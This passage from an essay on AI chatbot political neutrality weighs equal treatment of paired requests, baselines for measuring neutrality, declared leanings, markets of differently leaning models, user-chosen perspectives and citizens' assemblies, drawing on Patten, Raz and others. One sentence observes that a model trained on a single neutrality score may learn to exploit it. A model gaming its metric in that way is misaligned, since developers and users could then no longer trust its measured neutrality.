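Patten accepts the conclusion but denies that it undermines neutrality. He treats neutrality as a "downstream" value, which people adopt in particular situations because of other values that need not be neutral. The United States might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden, which is also neutral. It would be acting out of partiality to Sweden, but it can still treat Denmark and Norway alike. Patten bases his own theory on the value of giving everyone a fair opportunity to live by the ideals they actually hold.

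He explains the fairness part with an example. A local authority plans to build an expensive lacrosse facility with tax money, but nothing comparable for other residents. Anyone is free to take up lacrosse, so the authority hasn't formally excluded anybody. But residents who don't care for the game have to pay for other people's enjoyment, and have less money left for their own. A developer could defend equal treatment on similar grounds, because people on both sides pay for the same chatbot, and a subscriber who gets a worse essay is subsidising a better one for somebody else.

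Basing neutrality on a value also limits it in two ways. Patten says the state owes no neutrality to outlooks that would deny other people the same opportunity, and that even where it does owe neutrality, weightier considerations can sometimes override it. Under such a theory, a chatbot would not have to write an equally good case for taking the vote away from a religious minority. A developer who claimed to be neutral between all outlooks could not explain why the chatbot refused to write one.

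This reply answers critics who say that neutrality is incoherent because it has a source, but it gives the theocrat no reason to accept the arrangement. The developer also has to decide which outlooks are hostile enough to others' freedom to lose their claim to equal treatment, and in live disputes each side may accuse the other of such hostility. Opponents of abortion say that it denies the fetus any future, while supporters of abortion rights say that a ban takes away a woman's control over her life. Fisher and colleagues concede that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept that it rests on particular values such as tolerance. A developer can therefore claim to be neutral within limits, provided it states the limits and the values that set them.

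### What equal treatment still has to decide

None of these arguments refutes the rule of treating swapped requests alike, but the rule is incomplete. A developer who adopts it has to decide what counts as equal treatment, which requests are counterparts, and when different treatment is justified.

Patten has to say what equality consists of, because if two policies can be compared only by their results, his theory becomes the same as neutrality of effect. He answers with the example of a philanthropist who supports two projects and could give both the same sum, or give each the amount that would make them equally successful. The difference is easy to see with money. For a chatbot, the closest equivalents to money are the quantity of evidence, the effort put into a task and the number of caveats, and these can conflict. If the case for a policy takes a paragraph to explain and the case against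 it takes a sentence, answers of equal length are not equally thorough.

Patten describes three ways for a state to treat people equally, and each has a counterpart in chatbots. The state can apply general rules that single nobody out, as a model does if it follows the same instructions for an essay on abortion as for one on football. It can provide something that nearly everyone values, such as a fire service, as a model does when it tells any voter where to find a polling station. Or it can give different groups different but comparable things, such as a skateboard park for some residents and a swimming pool for others. A model takes this third approach when it writes a speech for each side in terms that the side's own supporters would recognise. Only this approach requires someone to judge what is comparable.

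Choosing which requests a model must handle equally well is a political judgment. The counterpart to a campaign to lower the voting age to 16 might be a campaign to raise it to 21, or one to keep it at 18. Pairing 16 with 21 makes the present age the middle position, while pairing 16 with 18 leaves the proposal to raise the age out of the test. The Center for AI Safety made such a choice when it paired Hasan Piker with Nick Fuentes. A developer that picks weak counterparts because it thinks one side deserves to lose is no longer neutral in aim, even though it treats the pairs equally.

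Differences between answers can also be deserved. If a user asks for short biographies of two mayors from opposing parties, and one has a conviction for fraud, a fair biography mentions the conviction. A crude comparison would show the two answers to be unequal. The tester can avoid this by inventing a mayor, keeping the record fixed and changing only the party. Kwame Anthony Appiah has proposed a similar test for governments, asking whether officials would have treated a person better if they had not regarded that person as a member of a particular group.

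Testers can give two invented politicians the same record, but they cannot do this with Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, whose records are part of who they are. If a model writes more warmly about one of them, the tester has to judge whether his presidency justifies the difference, and that judgment is a political position. A developer that aims for equal treatment therefore still takes political positions, though on narrower questions than what the top rate of income tax should be. It can also publish its test pairs and its reasons, so critics can object to a particular pair.

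The rule also needs a limit on what it covers. Raz distinguished narrow neutrality, which covers only things the sides want because of their conflict, such as weapons, from comprehensive neutrality, which covers everything useful to them, including food. A chatbot that writes speeches equally well for two political parties may still help one party more with its spreadsheets, if that party's campaigners use the chatbot more. Few people would call this political bias, so developers in practice aim for narrow neutrality. Raz denied that the state could draw this boundary, because its citizens disagree about how to live, and everything in life is relevant to that disagreement. A chatbot's developer can draw it more easily if it claims to be neutral only about elections and a list of public disputes.

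### Degrees of neutrality and what they are measured from

Even when people agree on what neutrality means, a language model cannot be perfectly neutral. Fisher and colleagues point out that people with their own biases write the training text and rate the model's answers. Models also choose words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

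They respond by aiming for approximations, relying on Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, defines neutral writing as setting out all sides of a disputed question without implying that any one is correct. He grants that neutrality towards all cultures and periods of history is probably impossible in practice, and he also accepts that neutrality comes in degrees.

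Iwasa, however, reads Raz as arguing that a state cannot achieve neutrality or even approximate it. The two readings are compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only relative to a baseline that someone has chosen.

In the car ban example, the choice of baseline can determine which chatbot counts as more neutral. Suppose one chatbot's answer moves opinion from 60–40 to 56–44 and a rival's moves it to 59–41. If the baseline is the split before anyone read anything, the rival is more neutral, because it is one point away instead of four. But suppose that, without a chatbot, these people would have read the local newspaper and ended up at 55–45. If that is the baseline, the first chatbot is more neutral, because it is one point away and the rival is four.

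Degrees of equal treatment are easier to define, because each answer is compared with the model's own answer to the opposing request. If one model treats the sides unevenly in 5 of 100 pairs of requests and another does so in 20, the first is more neutral on those pairs, and we can say so without locating a political centre. The comparison is harder with several measures, because one model can be more even in tone while another is more even in how well it does the tasks, as with Claude 3 Opus and o3.

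Dai and Xiao argue that developers should keep several such conflicting measures instead of settling on one. Each measure represents what some group means by neutrality, so dropping one excludes that group's view. A model trained on a single score may also learn to exploit it.

They draw a parallel with fairness in prediction, where mathematicians have proved that no system can meet three common definitions of fairness at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have identical base rates. Later researchers allowed a small disparity instead of none and, across 18 real data sets, found many models that nearly met fairness measures that cannot all be met exactly. Political neutrality may not behave in the same way, and the two chatbots in the car example could not both be close to 60–40 and 55–45. Still, a proof that perfection is impossible does little to show how close a developer can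 get.

Keeping several measures also has drawbacks. When a change improves one measure and worsens another, the developer has to decide which matters more, and a developer with many measures can advertise only the flattering ones.

### Doing without a single neutral model

If every centre is contestable, a developer could declare the model's leanings instead of claiming to have found one. Newspapers with a known editorial line have long done this, and their readers can allow for it. Declaring a lean is more honest than hiding it, and users remain free to consult a model they expect to disagree with.

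But Fisher and colleagues note that a biased model can influence even users who know about its bias. A declaration also needs a baseline, because "leans left" has to mean left of something. Fisher and colleagues suggest a separate label for each country and language, which deals with differences between countries but leaves open who should write the labels. They name governments, companies and users as candidates.

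Another option is to have many models with different leanings. Fisher and colleagues base the case for this on the "marketplace of ideas", the view that the best ideas win when many compete, which the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). No single company's blind spots would then shape what everyone reads, and nobody would have to agree on a definition of the centre. Minority outlooks that a balanced answer leaves out could have their own models.

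A market can offer a variety of models without each user getting a variety of views. The Grok and OpenAI models in the Convovo study picked opposite parties, but someone who uses only one of them gets only one side. Training a leading model is also so expensive that poorer groups are unlikely to get one. Fisher and colleagues warn that a push for diversity could spread models that promote misinformation. A government would struggle to require a mix of views, at least in the United States, where the Supreme Court has treated companies' content moderation decisions as protected speech.

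A single developer could instead let users choose the perspective. This fits Patten's principle well, since it helps people pursue their own ideals. An adult who wants a socialist or a Christian conservative adviser gets one, and the developer doesn't have to decide which is better. Fisher and colleagues compare a model that mirrors its user to a therapist who repeats a patient's thought back to stay neutral.

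The danger is that people will choose to hear what they already believe. Fisher and colleagues cite several studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their own views. In the car ban example, if all 100 people chose an adviser from their own camp and nobody changed sides, the split would stay at 60 to 40. The developer would have achieved neutrality of effect, but only because nobody had heard a good argument from the other side. The developer would also still control the options, including how moderate the "conservative" one is and whether any of them may dispute vaccine safety.

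Finally, the public could set the centre through a citizens' assembly. Equal treatment leaves some political questions open, such as which requests from opposing sides count as equivalent and which outlooks forfeit equal treatment. An assembly has a better claim to answer these questions than a company does, because its members resemble the population, hear evidence and have to explain themselves to people who disagree. The centre it chose would still be a position, but the public could see where it came from and a later assembly could revise it.

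Deliberation still leaves the problem of the reference population, because a Swedish assembly has no authority over Americans, and a chatbot serves both. Fisher and colleagues also warn that democratic methods of choosing answers tend to favour the majority, are hard to run at scale and have to keep up with changing social norms. An assembly's organisers also influence its decisions by choosing the witnesses and writing the questions. An assembly would have less power over the answers if it ruled only on lists of counterparts and reasonable views instead of voting on the answers themselves, but a minority whose view it left off the list would still have grounds to call the model biased.
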